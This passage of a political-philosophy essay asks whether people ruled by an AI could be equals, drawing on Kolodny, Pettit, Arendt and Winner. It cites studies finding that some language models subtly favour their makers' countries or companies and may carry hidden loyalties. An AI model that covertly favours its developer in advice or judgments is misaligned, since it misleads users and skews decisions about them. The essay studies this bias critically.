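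In a footnote, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a law article on whether language models can approximate judgments of reasonableness, calls this theory "quaint". Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies more fully that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, which AI judges might serve in other ways. It could therefore be necessary for human judges but not for AI ones. For example, a human judge who might face the same law has a reason not to be cruel, but an AI's designers could directly limit the sentences it imposes.

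This is persuasive about cruelty, but may not account for everything that shared vulnerability does. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. The difficulty is clear with simple systems. A program that shortened one prison sentence in twenty at random would be acting by chance, and one that shortened the sentences of parents with sick children would be applying a rule. Mercy is harder to rule out for an AI that could take in a defendant's whole life story and be moved by it, if such an AI is possible.

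Mercy is also awkward for an egalitarian to defend. When a judge can choose whether to spare a defendant, the defendant has a reason to flatter her. Sparks and Jayaram want automation partly to remove that reason. One could keep some mercy and limit the danger by giving the power to a jury, whose members go back to being ordinary citizens when the trial ends.

### Being able to blame an official

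Sparks and Jayaram doubt that being able to imagine trading places with a judge is enough. They are more interested in an actual reversal, where a citizen whose conduct is judged by an official can judge the official in return. Among equals, anyone can tell an official that he ought to be ashamed of himself, whereas in a caste system, low-caste people may not reproach those above them, whose decisions are supposed to be beyond criticism.

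Sparks and Jayaram are thinking of what philosophers, following P. F. Strawson, call "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and blame, which respond to the good or ill will a person shows. We can criticize a machine as we might criticize a bad map, but resenting it makes little sense if it has no will. Blame also gives people some influence, since a housing officer who has to face an angry family may look at the file again. Officials have power over us, but we can make them feel bad about how they use it. In this respect, Sparks and Jayaram call officials our "moral-evaluative inferiors".

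They claim only that the ability to resent each other may be a necessary part of equality. It is not sufficient, since husbands and wives have always had it and marriage has often been extremely unequal. They think a couple who could criticize but never resent each other would be missing something, but they are unsure that citizens need the same ability, because "society, after all, isn't like a marriage".

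A further problem is that people have unequal power to make officials feel bad. An articulate, well-dressed man with a lawyer will usually do this better than a frightened teenager. Automation therefore takes away some influence that people never shared equally.

Sparks and Jayaram accept that people could fittingly blame an AI that had something like a will. This makes it harder to combine their complaint with Pettit's. Because a simple system has no will, people cannot blame it, but it may also be unable to dominate them. An AI with a will could dominate people, but they could also blame it. The two complaints apply together only if the AI has a will and blame has no effect on it. Such an AI might understand why a family resents its decision but treat the resentment only as information about the family.

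### Rule by nobody

In a 1969 essay in The New York Review of Books, the political theorist Hannah Arendt described bureaucracy in terms that fit AI rule well. She called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and insisted that this "is not no-rule". In a fully developed bureaucracy, people have nobody to argue with, bring grievances to or put pressure on. Where everyone is equally powerless, she wrote, "we have a tyranny without a tyrant". She thought this made violence more attractive. First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody* quotes her remark that it becomes impossible to "localize responsibility and to identify the enemy".

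Arendt's view is compatible with the draft-lottery argument that people without any influence are equal, but she denies that this makes their situation acceptable. In her view, they have lost political freedom, meaning the power to act. Her argument therefore shows why equality among the subjects of AI rule might not be worth much to them, though it does not show that AI rule makes anybody inferior.

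Arendt's "Nobody" was always made up of people. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Bureaucratic Danger in Academia* (2022), her early work described colonial bureaucracies in India, Egypt and Algeria as racist rule through personal power, outside the law. She later worried that university-educated elites would replace self-government in Western republics. A reformer could hope to find and remove these people, whereas an AI with no controllers would be much closer to a real nobody.

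AI rule might be better than Arendt's bureaucracy in one way, because people would have something to argue with. A conversational AI could hear a complaint at any hour, answer every argument and reverse its decision if the argument was good. But people would have no way to put pressure on it. A strike hurts a government that needs taxes and votes, but an AI that needed neither could outlast the strikers.

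### AI at the border

*Dehumanising Borders* (Branford 2026) tests the idea of a missing relationship on immigration decisions. The human system is unequal. Germany rejects around 22 percent of African visa applicants and around 2 percent of North Americans and Australians. Officials work from narrow lists of questions and often give vague reasons for refusing. An AI could interview any number of people without getting tired, apply the same criteria to all and give reasons specific to each case.

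Branford objects even assuming that the AI is unbiased and has an accurate picture of each applicant. People relate as equals only if each recognizes the other as someone whose claims matter. Branford argues that an AI can imitate this recognition but cannot give it, because it does not understand the moral world in which people make such claims and has no continuing self. Someone who has overcome many obstacles to reach the border and is then referred to a chatbot may conclude that her future did not merit a human being's attention.

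The objection about recognition depends on what AI can do. Branford says an AI would need machine equivalents of human moral sensitivities, which are well beyond our grasp at present. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think an AI could in principle have a sense of justice without having feelings. If they are right, developers may one day build an AI border official that can do at least some of what Branford thinks is missing.

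Branford's other objection would still hold. Citizens of rich countries already stand in an unequal relationship with migrants, and handing the decisions to a machine lets them abandon that relationship instead of repairing it. Branford compares them to feudal lords who leave decisions about their serfs' lives to the weather or a roll of the dice, which would not make the lords and serfs equals.

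But the comparison works because the lords choose the dice and never roll them for their own land. Citizens who install an AI at the border likewise impose it on people who had no say. In both cases the wrong is between people, and using dice or an AI helps to hide it. Branford considers letting applicants choose the AI themselves, or using it only to review human refusals. Either change would make the imposition less serious.

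If a single AI ruled everybody, nobody would be in the lords' position, but people would lose the chance to treat one another as equals when making decisions about one another's lives. This would not reduce relational equality if relational equality only forbids bad relationships, but it would be a serious loss on Anderson's more demanding, democratic ideal.

### Whether blaming the designers is enough

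Perhaps people could blame the AI's designers instead, as they might blame a clerk's boss when the clerk had no choice. Suppose an AI evicts a tenant because its records show he has moved out, when he has been in hospital for four months. The designers come to a public hearing, accept responsibility and apologize.

If the system's builders were careless, for instance because they never considered long hospital stays, they are the right people for him to resent. But if they built a good system that goes wrong once in ten million cases, it is hard to say what they did wrong. In either case, they can't tell him why they chose to evict *him*, because they had never heard of him. A human official could have told him, and he could have asked her to reconsider.

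The designers could make their apology worth more by changing the system, but only if they still control it. The more readily they adjust its decisions in response to people's anger, the more those decisions become their own, and the more they look like everyone's superiors. If they have given up control, as in Case 3, they are no longer in charge, but they can offer the tenant only regret. The AI may also still be evicting people in a hundred years, when the designers are dead.

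Elected overseers would be better people to blame. They could correct the system, and their power over it would be less objectionable because voters could remove them. But they would answer mainly for the system as a whole, and still no official would have considered the tenant's case. The overseers could change that only by bringing back human discretion, at least for appeals.

Pettit thinks people can object to domination even when nobody is to blame for it, and can address the objection to a bystander who can put things right. If an old marriage law leaves wives at their husbands' mercy, the wives can complain to today's legislature, although its members did not write the law. Under AI rule, people could complain to whoever could still restrain the AI. If nobody could, they could only ask the AI to limit its own power, and they would have no way to make it agree.

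## Whether people can have superiors they cannot identify

People ruled by an AI might not know whether anybody controls it. They would see a machine that treats everyone alike, while an engineer might be able to change any decision it makes. According to the standard reply, she would be their superior even if they didn't know about her.

People can have a superior whose name they don't know. A conscript may never find out which general sent him to the front, but he knows that there is one, and he salutes the officers in between. Nobody shows such deference to an engineer who controls the AI without anyone suspecting it. If rank depends partly on how other people see and treat you, her secret power may not put her above anybody.

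### What turns greater power into superiority

Kolodny does not think that greater power alone makes someone a superior, so he denies that the gentle giant on the hill is the villagers' superior. According to Pettit, Kolodny also requires either that the stronger party exercise the power or endorse the imbalance, for example by welcoming it, or that the weaker party submit, by fearing that the stronger will use the power or by being grateful that they don't.

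Any one of these is enough. Pettit suggests that the weaker party could end the subordination by refusing to submit. That would work only if the stronger party neither used nor endorsed the power, since a slave whose master whips him for defiance is still a slave.

Kolodny also writes that the greater power can be "real or believed". If a company's directors lost control of an AI years ago, they might still be everyone's superiors, because people fear what they think the directors can do. The secret engineer, by contrast, has the power but isn't known to have it.

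Pettit concludes that subordination is "essentially subjective", meaning that nobody is subordinated unless the weaker party is aware of the other's greater power. He contrasts this with domination, which doesn't require awareness. Suppose a man learns that a former neighbour ran the secret police and could have had him arrested at any time. Pettit would say that the man was less free while they were neighbours, even though he felt free. If Pettit is right about both ideas, the secret engineer dominates everybody but is nobody's superior. This would be true even if she rewrote the AI's decisions every morning, as long as nobody noticed.

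### Whether inferiority has to be felt

Pettit probably reads too much into Kolodny's condition, though this would be a serious problem for the standard reply if he were right. Pettit describes the stronger party as exercising power "presumably in a way that the weaker registers", and the word "presumably" shows that this is his own inference. Exercise and endorsement are both up to the stronger party, and only submission concerns how the weaker party reacts.

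Kolodny's hitchhiker example also counts against Pettit's reading. A black hitchhiker who is new to the area may not know that drivers stop for white people, and may blame his long wait on bad luck. He still has less power over drivers than a white hitchhiker does, and Kolodny's description of the case doesn't require him to know this.

Icardi quotes a sentence from *The Pecking Order* that seems to support Pettit. It says that imbalances of power and authority create objectionable hierarchy only if a difference in regard comes with them. If that were Kolodny's settled view, the engineer's secret power might be harmless, since nobody thinks more highly of her because of it. But in his 2025 replies Kolodny lists greater power, greater authority *or* greater unmerited regard as grounds for complaint, so greater power alone can be enough. The quoted sentence also closely resembles a view he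 argues against elsewhere, so he may have been stating an opponent's position.

Whatever Kolodny meant, people probably don't have to feel inferior to be treated as inferiors. If a man's colleagues mock him whenever he leaves the room, their politeness to his face doesn't make him their equal.

### Hierarchy as a matter of shared norms

A more radical view is that power alone does not make anyone a superior. Han van Wietmarschen (2021), in *What is social hierarchy?*, argues that hierarchies consist of social norms that require people to value some people more than others. By a social norm he means, roughly, a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most others follow it and that most others think they ought to. One position ranks above another when following the norms means valuing its occupants more.

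On a hospital ward, for example, the norms may let surgeons overrule nurses and treat their own time as more important. A surgeon married to one of the nurses may love him more than she loves any other colleague, but at work the norms still require her to put the other surgeons first. Such a hierarchy can exist even if nobody believes that the people at the top deserve their position. A schoolgirl can praise the leader of the popular group just to avoid ridicule, and her praise still helps keep the leader on top.

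On this view, force alone does not create a hierarchy. Van Wietmarschen's example is the medieval raid, in which armed knights burned the crops and villages of defenceless peasants. The peasants ranked below their own lords, to whom they owed loyalty, but they owed none to a foreign knight, who merely had overwhelming force. If the knight was not their superior, a hidden engineer can hardly be anyone's superior, because no norm can require people to defer to a position they don't know exists.

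On this view, even controllers whom everybody knows about might not be superiors. Suppose people knew that a company's directors could retrain the AI but respected them no more than they respected anyone else. Van Wietmarschen would find a hierarchy only if the norms required people to accept the directors' authority, because he counts that as a way of valuing them more.

He has a good reason not to equate hierarchy with unequal power, since unequal power is everywhere. If two people want the only copy of a newspaper, whoever grabs it first frustrates the other. And if we ranked people by their total power, a London philosopher might come between the president of Chile and a factory worker in Japan, although the three have nothing to do with one another. Kolodny deals with such cases differently, by requiring a genuine relationship and allowing for tempering factors.

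In *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere reports Kolodny's answer to the idea that valuing matters and power does not. Kolodny argues that for this to be true, there would have to be cases in which one person wields power over another and nobody knows it, not even the person who wields it. We might imagine a pensioner whose grocery orders set the price of bread for a whole country through a chain of software that nobody can trace. The point seems to be that such cases are extremely unusual, and that somebody nearly always knows who is above whom when people exercise power over others.

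The secret engineer falls between the pensioner and an ordinary boss. She knows that she has the final say over people who think she is their equal, but no shared norm supports this ranking. Kolodny's answer therefore does not settle her case.

I think the better argument against van Wietmarschen is that, on his view, an unpopular ruler could stop being anyone's superior by going into hiding and ruling through a machine. That is hard to believe if superiority is what egalitarians object to.

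He could reply that he is explaining what hierarchy is, not what is wrong with it, and that hidden rule may be wrong for other reasons. That is fair, but then a relational egalitarian cannot use his account to decide whether to worry about the engineer.

### Inferiority without an identifiable superior

In the cases so far, someone has been superior to the rest, even if nobody knew it. Some philosophers think that people can also be dominated when no particular person dominates them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, theorists disagree about who or what can dominate, and about whether domination requires exercising power or only having it.

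Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) approaches both disputes through the example of a mugger with a gun in a park. He could shoot anyone there, but saying that he dominates everyone in the park ignores the difference between his victim and the other visitors. Saying that he dominates only the person he is aiming at equates domination with interference.

Gädeke's solution, as Icardi explains it, depends on where an attacker's power comes from. If he has power only because he has caught someone alone in a hidden corner, he would lose it as soon as a passer-by turned up. Gädeke calls this power opportunistic and denies that it is domination. But if a man attacks a woman in a society whose sexist norms give men power over women, his power is robust, and he does dominate her.

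Gädeke calls this interpersonal domination, because the woman faces a particular dominator. Gädeke thinks the same norms also dominate women "systemically". They limit what a woman can do even if she avoids depending on any man. Gädeke calls the people who sustain the norms in their everyday lives "peripheral agents", and they do not individually dominate her. Pettit would say that a woman who avoids all such relationships is only at risk of domination.

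Icardi uses this idea against Kolodny. An unemployed person has no boss, so no employer has power over her yet, but she still seems to rank below other people in a social hierarchy. Icardi thinks Kolodny has trouble explaining this, because he treats claims against inferiority as claims against other people and says that one person can have power *over* another only by interacting with them. Kolodny could reply that society holds unemployed people in low regard, but Icardi doubts that low regard matters much without unequal power. Employees, for example, do not become their employer's superiors by having a low opinion of him.

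Kolodny replies that his account already covers these cases, because a person can have less power *in comparison with* others without being under anyone's power. He discusses an example of Gädeke's in which a taxi driver ignores the person of colour at the front of a queue and stops for the white person who is next. The white passenger has done nothing to the person of colour, but has more power over cab drivers. The unemployed person's case could be similar, for instance if landlords accept tenants with jobs but turn her away.

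Kolodny also doubts that "domination" is the right word, since it is hard to say who the dominator is. Gädeke says that the people who keep the norms going are not the dominators. It would be odd to give that name to the people who benefit, because they may have no power to affect the others at all. He thinks one could call them a dominant group but not a dominating one.

This reply seems largely successful, though it makes superiority much less personal than the word suggests. On Kolodny's account, the white passenger can be one of the other person's superiors even if he is a tourist who has no idea why the cab stopped.

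Kolodny also argues that systemic domination cannot just mean living under norms that one does not control, because then everyone would suffer it, including the men in the park, and Gädeke denies that they do. So an AI does not systemically dominate people merely because nobody can control it. It would do so only if its rules gave some people more power than others.

### Two secret controllers and an AI without one

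Suppose an engineer has kept a password that lets her change any decision of a ruling AI, and nobody else knows. In one version, she never uses it. In another, she uses it once, to have the AI order a neighbour to pay a fine or cut down a tree that blocks her evening sun. He cuts down the tree, believing that the AI has weighed his interests fairly against everyone else's.

Suppose instead that nobody has a password. The AI applies one rule to all workers: anyone who has worked for 20 years without a break can demand a pay rise, and the employer must grant it. Many more men than women qualify, because many women have taken time off to raise children.

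| View | Controller never intervenes | Controller intervenes once | No controller, unequal effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolodny, if inferiority can go unnoticed | Inferiority only if she endorses her power | Inferiority | Inferiority between the groups |
| Kolodny as Pettit reads him | No inferiority | None unless people notice her power | Inferiority only if people notice |
| Van Wietmarschen | No hierarchy | No hierarchy | Hierarchy only if norms require people to value one group more |
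| Gädeke | Domination only if her power is robust | Domination only if her power is robust | Systemic domination |
| Pettit on domination | Domination | Domination | None between the groups, unless some can interfere with others at will |

The engineer who never intervenes is harder to classify than the table suggests, because her classification depends largely on why she doesn't. If she hates having the password and is looking for a safe way to destroy it, she is like the gentle giant. If she enjoys knowing that everyone lives as they do by her permission, she endorses her power, and Kolodny's condition seems to make her everyone's superior. It is a little odd that the standing of billions of people should depend on her private feelings. If she has forgotten that the password exists, even Pettit would not say that she dominates anyone, since he thinks a dominator must know about the power.

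The engineer might also read each of the AI's decisions before it takes effect and let them all stand. She would arguably be exercising her power even though she never changed anything, just as a governor who studies each condemned prisoner's petition and never grants a pardon has still decided every case.

Gädeke's verdict depends on how secure the engineer's power is. If anyone who discovered the password would delete it that afternoon, her position is rather like that of the mugger in the hidden corner. Secret power is often fragile in this way. Even a password that nobody could delete might not make her power robust in Gädeke's sense, because she traces robust power to the structure of society and not to technical skill. It would be easier to call the power robust if the engineer's employer had arranged it and the law protected the arrangement as a trade secret. (Real AI systems might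 have hidden loyalties too.)

When the engineer intervenes over the tree, her neighbour notices the exercise of power but attributes it to the AI. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, he is therefore not her inferior. But if he found out about the password a year later, he would say that he had been her inferior at least since he cut down the tree, not that he became so on finding out. This is a good reason to prefer the reading on which inferiority can go unnoticed.

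The neighbour has other complaints too. *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* argues that a complaint about interference in one's choices is really about either having worse choices than one was entitled to or an invasion of one's person or property. It was his tree, so he has some complaint of this sort. But he would have much the same complaint if a vandal had cut it down at night, so it does not cover his being made to cut it down himself, on the orders of a woman he took for his equal.

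A single intervention may be enough to make her the neighbour's superior. *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Adam Lovett, 2024) defends the intuition that coercion is objectionable because it subordinates its victim, even when the coercer is a mugger. If Lovett is right, the threat of a fine subordinated the neighbour, however briefly.

In Kolodny's comparative sense, the engineer may also have become the superior of people whose trees she left alone, because she has used a power over her neighbour that nobody else on the street has. Although she used it only once, the imbalance continues because she still has the password.

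When nobody controls the AI, Kolodny would say the women have a complaint even though nobody designed the rule to favour men and nobody can change it. A man who demands a pay rise and gets it has used a power over his employer that most women lack. So taking away everyone's control over an AI is not enough to make people equals.

Van Wietmarschen's worry about finding hierarchy everywhere also applies here, since almost any uniform rule helps some people more than others. For example, courts that open at 8 a.m. suit early risers. Kolodny can answer that most such advantages are too limited or too easy to escape to matter much. The pay rule is more serious because it affects people's bargaining power for decades, and a woman of 50 cannot go back and work through the years she spent at home.

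It is less clear what anyone could do about her complaint. When social arrangements give some people more power than others, the natural remedy on Kolodny's view is to change them, but nobody can change this AI. The men did not write the rule and cannot repeal it, but they could refuse to demand the rise, or employers could offer it to women who had taken time off, if the AI allowed it.

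## Whether designers exercise power through what they build

People built the AI that imposed the pay rule, even though nobody meant the rule to favour men. Those who think an AI's controllers are everyone's superiors may say that its builders rule through it, because whoever makes a machine has power over everyone who has to live with it. This idea is older than modern AI, and its most famous example concerns some bridges near New York.

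### Winner's two claims about technology

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that tools themselves can have politics, contrary to the common view that tools are neutral and only their users have politics. He made two claims, one much stronger than the other.

The weaker claim is that a design can settle a dispute in someone's favour. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, put about 200 low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. Some cleared the kerb by only nine feet, too low for the twelve-foot buses. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, Winner wrote that Moses wanted to keep buses off the parkways to keep poor and black New Yorkers away from Jones Beach, a public park. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach. On this account, the bridges continued to exclude the people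 he was prejudiced against long after he lost office.

The stronger claim is that some technologies need a particular political order, or at least suit one. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb. Any state that has one needs a strict chain of command to control it, even if the state is otherwise a democracy. Solar power has a looser connection with politics. Its advocates claim only that it suits a decentralized society, because people can build it in small units.

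AI in general seems more like a road network than like the atom bomb. It can help citizens understand a budget or help the police track them, depending on how people design and use it. A single AI that ruled everyone might be closer to the bomb, because anybody who could tamper with it could rewrite the law. Winner discusses a similar worry that if power stations widely used plutonium as fuel, governments could cite the risk of theft to justify background checks, wiretapping and informers. The guardians of a ruling AI would likewise have good reason to keep nearly everyone else away from it, which would give them special power.

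But a bomb may have to be ready within minutes, while a change to an AI's values could usually wait for a public vote. Several institutions could also each hold part of the access. So AI rule seems to suit a small group of guardians, but it doesn't strictly require one.

### What survives if the bridge story is wrong

The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the bridge story to two interviews in Caro's book, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner. Decades after Moses built the bridges, the planner had measured a couple of them and inferred the motive. Joerges knew of no earlier source.

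Joerges also found that American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to. Higher bridges would have cost much more, and people could get to Long Island's beaches by other roads. Joerges still called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel".

Later evidence gives Caro some support. The planning historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*. He told Newsday for *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* that Moses's bridges were usually at least a foot lower.

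The historian Vincent Cannato replies in *Buttigieg’s ‘Systemic Racism’ Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses* that low bridges do not prove a racist motive. He cites a 1937 timetable listing daily buses from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. He adds that black people made up less than 5 percent of the city's population in 1930, so the bridges would mostly have kept out working-class whites. This counts against racial prejudice as the motive, but not against class prejudice, which Caro also alleged. The bridges seem to have been unusually low, but nobody has shown why, and they cannot have done much to keep people off the beach.

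Winner's weaker claim does not depend on the Moses example. In the 1880s, Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. But by then, unskilled men working the machines had replaced the skilled moulders who had organized the union, and the union had collapsed. Winner, following the historian Robert Ozanne, thinks McCormick chose the machines in order to settle his dispute with the union.

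But McCormick's power over the moulders came from owning the factory, which let him decide who worked there and with what equipment. The machines gave him a new way to use that power, but they gave their inventors no power over the moulders. This fits Joerges's conclusion that the power of a built thing lies in "authorization", meaning people's rights to own it, use it or pass through it, and hardly ever in its shape. For example, a rule against buses keeps them off a parkway however high its bridges are.

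Joerges's conclusion matters for AI because a model that makes odd decisions about inheritance does not rule anyone until courts and police act on them. The people who gave the model that authority may have more power than those who trained it, especially if they could have picked another model.

Software can depend less on courts and police for enforcement than a statute does. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000) that code, the software and hardware that make up cyberspace, regulates life there. Code determines how easy it is to protect one's privacy or censor someone else. Lessig thought people overlooked this because they equated liberty with freedom from government.

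In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) gives the example of a four-foot boundary that Meta put around every avatar in its virtual world, Horizons, so that users could not grope one another's avatars. A law against groping relies on victims to report it and courts to punish it, but the boundary makes it impossible. Whoever at Meta can reduce the boundary to two feet therefore has some power over every user, and can exercise it without the police.

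### Causing an effect, intending it and holding power

Meta's designers foresaw what the boundary would do and could change it afterwards. Designers often can do neither, as with the mechanical tomato harvester, another of Winner's examples.

Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester from the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the machine had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner blamed a long pattern of agricultural research that favoured big business, and knew of nobody who thought the researchers had planned the outcome.

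The researchers helped cause the job losses, but this did not give them power over the tomato pickers. Suppose a picker lost her job in 1970. The engineer who designed the harvester's cutting blade had not chosen which farms would buy the harvester or which workers they would dismiss, and he could not have given her the job back. The grower who dismissed her could have rehired her. She might reasonably complain about both men, but only the grower had been able to tell her what to do.

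If the engineer had hated farm workers and hoped to ruin them, she would have had good reason to resent him, but he still would not have been her boss. Intending an effect and helping to cause it are not enough for power if other people decide whether it happens.

Someone can also hold power without having caused or intended anything. Suppose the harvester's manufacturer had built in a radio switch that could stop any machine in the field, and a new director inherited control of it. Even if she never used it, every grower with ripe tomatoes would want to stay on good terms with her.

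Holding power over people therefore seems to require being able to decide between different outcomes for them. Lazar's rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Taken alone, this test may count too many people as having power, including the engineer, who affected the pickers and could have worked on wheat instead. But Lazar also says that having power over someone means, at a minimum, being able to get them to do things they otherwise would not do. The engineer had no such control, since what happened to the pickers depended on growers, prices and whether somebody else would have built the machine.

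Fewer people would stand between the designers of a ruling AI and those it affects, because the AI would make decisions itself, whereas growers chose whether to buy a harvester. Contact tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic is a closer real case. Google and Apple developed the Bluetooth protocol that tracing apps needed to work well on their phones. They chose a decentralized design, which protected privacy but could not help health officials who traced contacts by hand. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance, and objects that public health authorities in democracies should have made this choice. The two companies caused the result, intended it and could have decided otherwise, so they do seem to have exercised power through their design.

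Lazar measures power by how much it can do to a person, how much of the person's life it covers and how many people are subject to it. The designers of a ruling AI would score very high on all three, provided the AI did what they chose.

### What training changes

Google and Apple's engineers could write down what their protocol should do, but nobody writes out a language model's conduct. Developers first train a network to predict an enormous amount of text, producing a "base model". They then "post-train" it on example answers and ratings of its answers until it behaves like an assistant. They choose the texts, the examples and the instructions for the raters, but no one chooses the billions of numbers that training sets, and the resulting behaviour can surprise everyone.

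A model's politics may therefore be partly accidental. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes any consistency in models' political positions as "an unintentional byproduct" of the network's structure, its training data and the methods used to train it to sound reasonable.

Lazar thinks that if designers or deployers effectively control a system, they hold the power and the system may be only their tool. But if its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it works at a speed and scale beyond their control, the system itself may be exercising power. Lazar expects the claim that AI systems can exercise power to become less controversial as AI advances, and he already considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems with power over their users. He does not think a system must be conscious or morally responsible to have such power.

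"Effective control" could mean choosing each thing a system does or being able to step in and change the system. OpenAI cannot foresee what ChatGPT will tell a particular man about his divorce, but it can retrain or withdraw the model. So AI systems can gain power without their makers losing it, just as a landlord keeps his power over his tenants when he sends in a bailiff who takes his orders.

### Whether models take their makers' side

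Researchers can partly test whether designers' choices show up in a model's politics. In an early large study, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, using whichever of the United Nations' six official languages each model supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably its writer seemed to view the person.

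Chinese models answering in Chinese tended to be more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini, for example, favoured people associated with progressive values more than xAI's Grok did.

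The study's title claims more than its evidence supports. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' beliefs or try to identify what caused the differences. A Chinese model's answers might reflect the Chinese internet more than the views of the engineers who trained it.

More recent work disagrees about the cause. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues. All nine leaned the same way on eight of them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite side. Changing the language of the question shifted the models' positions more than any other method in the study, which suggests some of the bias comes from their initial training text. A company has only loose control over that text because it cannot choose what people have written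 in Chinese or English.

By contrast, Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, locate one kind of bias in post-training, which companies control much more closely. They compared the base and post-trained versions of seven small models, each from a different company. The models read short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and the other country shoots it down. The models had to pick which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the countries' roles, and they relied mainly on the 31 of 79 stories for which the models gave coherent answers to the two questions.

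The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but after post-training its answers favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model towards its maker's side, so Chinese companies' models shifted towards China and Western companies' models shifted away from it. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that moved slightly against China.

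Six out of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a split at least this lopsided would happen one time in eight if each model were equally likely to move either way. A test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave a stronger result (p = 0.032), but Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. The base models may also have had undetected preferences.

Bladon and Bent could not tell whether any company had intended these results, but one of their checks suggests that at least some of Qwen's bias was unintended. When they replaced the real countries with invented ones, Qwen's output most favoured Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and was harshest on Bretherland, whose name sounds English. Even if someone at Alibaba wanted a model that defended China, it is hard to believe that anyone asked for one that defended an invented country with a Chinese-sounding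 name.

Loyalty to a company threatens equality more directly than loyalty to a country. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested for company loyalty by asking 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts and scored how favourable each answer was. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker more favourably than its competitors, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.00001). They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google, so this partiality does not seem inevitable.

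The effect was modest. Finke and Casper used a scale from -1 to 1, on which a model would score 1 if it were always entirely favourable to its own company and entirely unfavourable to the others. xAI's models scored 0.15. The partiality is hard to notice in ordinary use. In one of the more extreme examples, a customer had waited over a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and Anthropic's Claude advised them to keep the subscription. That might be good advice, and a bias would show only when compared with many similar answers about other companies.

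In its published constitution for Claude, Anthropic states that it does not want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. If Anthropic meant this, its training did not fully achieve it. Finke and Casper leave open whether developers gave their models this partiality on purpose or by accident, or whether it emerged in training as a form of misalignment.

This affects how much we blame the companies more than it affects whether people would be equal under such an AI. Suppose nobody can instruct a ruling AI, but it very slightly favours the company that made it. It decides thousands of disputes between that company's directors and their neighbours, tenants and employees, and the directors win a few more than they should. On Kolodny's account, the directors receive greater unmerited regard than other people, even though they never asked for it and have no control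 over the AI. The losing side might never discover the bias, since each judgment would look reasonable by itself.

### Less power or less skill

A defender of AI rule might welcome all this. If the specifiers cannot get the AI to do what they want, they do not rule through it, and their apparent power is only influence on a process they do not understand.

The obvious reply is that rulers often fail to get what they want. Suppose a parliament caps rents to help tenants, and landlords respond by selling their flats. A tenant who can no longer find anywhere to live will conclude that parliament used its power over housing badly, not that it has none. Clumsy rule can be worse for people than skilful rule, and it does not make them the ruler's equals.

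The comparison with parliament is fair as long as designers can also look at the results and try again. Designers who test a model, find that it favours them and leave it unchanged have made a decision, however the bias arose. They also start to meet Kolodny's condition that the stronger party endorse the imbalance. They can plead ignorance more plausibly about the first version of an AI than about the fifth. Some designers also deliberately alter models after release, and they can hardly blame the training process for those changes.

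The defender's argument is stronger for effects that the designers could neither foresee nor correct. A man who lets a tiger loose in a market square causes great fear, but he doesn't control whom it bites. If training produced values at random, the designers would be like him. They would be terribly reckless, but it would be strange to call them rulers.

Actual training lies somewhere between the parliament and the tiger, probably at a different point for each subject. The people who specify a ruling AI might settle how it treats privacy but have no idea how it will treat inheritance. They would then have power over everyone's privacy, but on inheritance they would be in the same position as everyone else unless they had kept the means to change how the AI rules.

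## Writing an AI's values once versus keeping control of it

In Case 3, a company sets the values of a ruling AI and then loses every means of changing them. When the company's people chose those values, they had more power over others than any king has had, but afterwards they have to obey the AI like everyone else. It is fairly easy to see why the directors in Case 2 are everyone's superiors, because they can step in whenever they like. It is harder to say what makes the people in Case 3 superiors, since they no longer have any say in how the AI rules. Political writers considered people in this position, whom they called lawgivers, long before AI.

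### Lawgivers who gave up power

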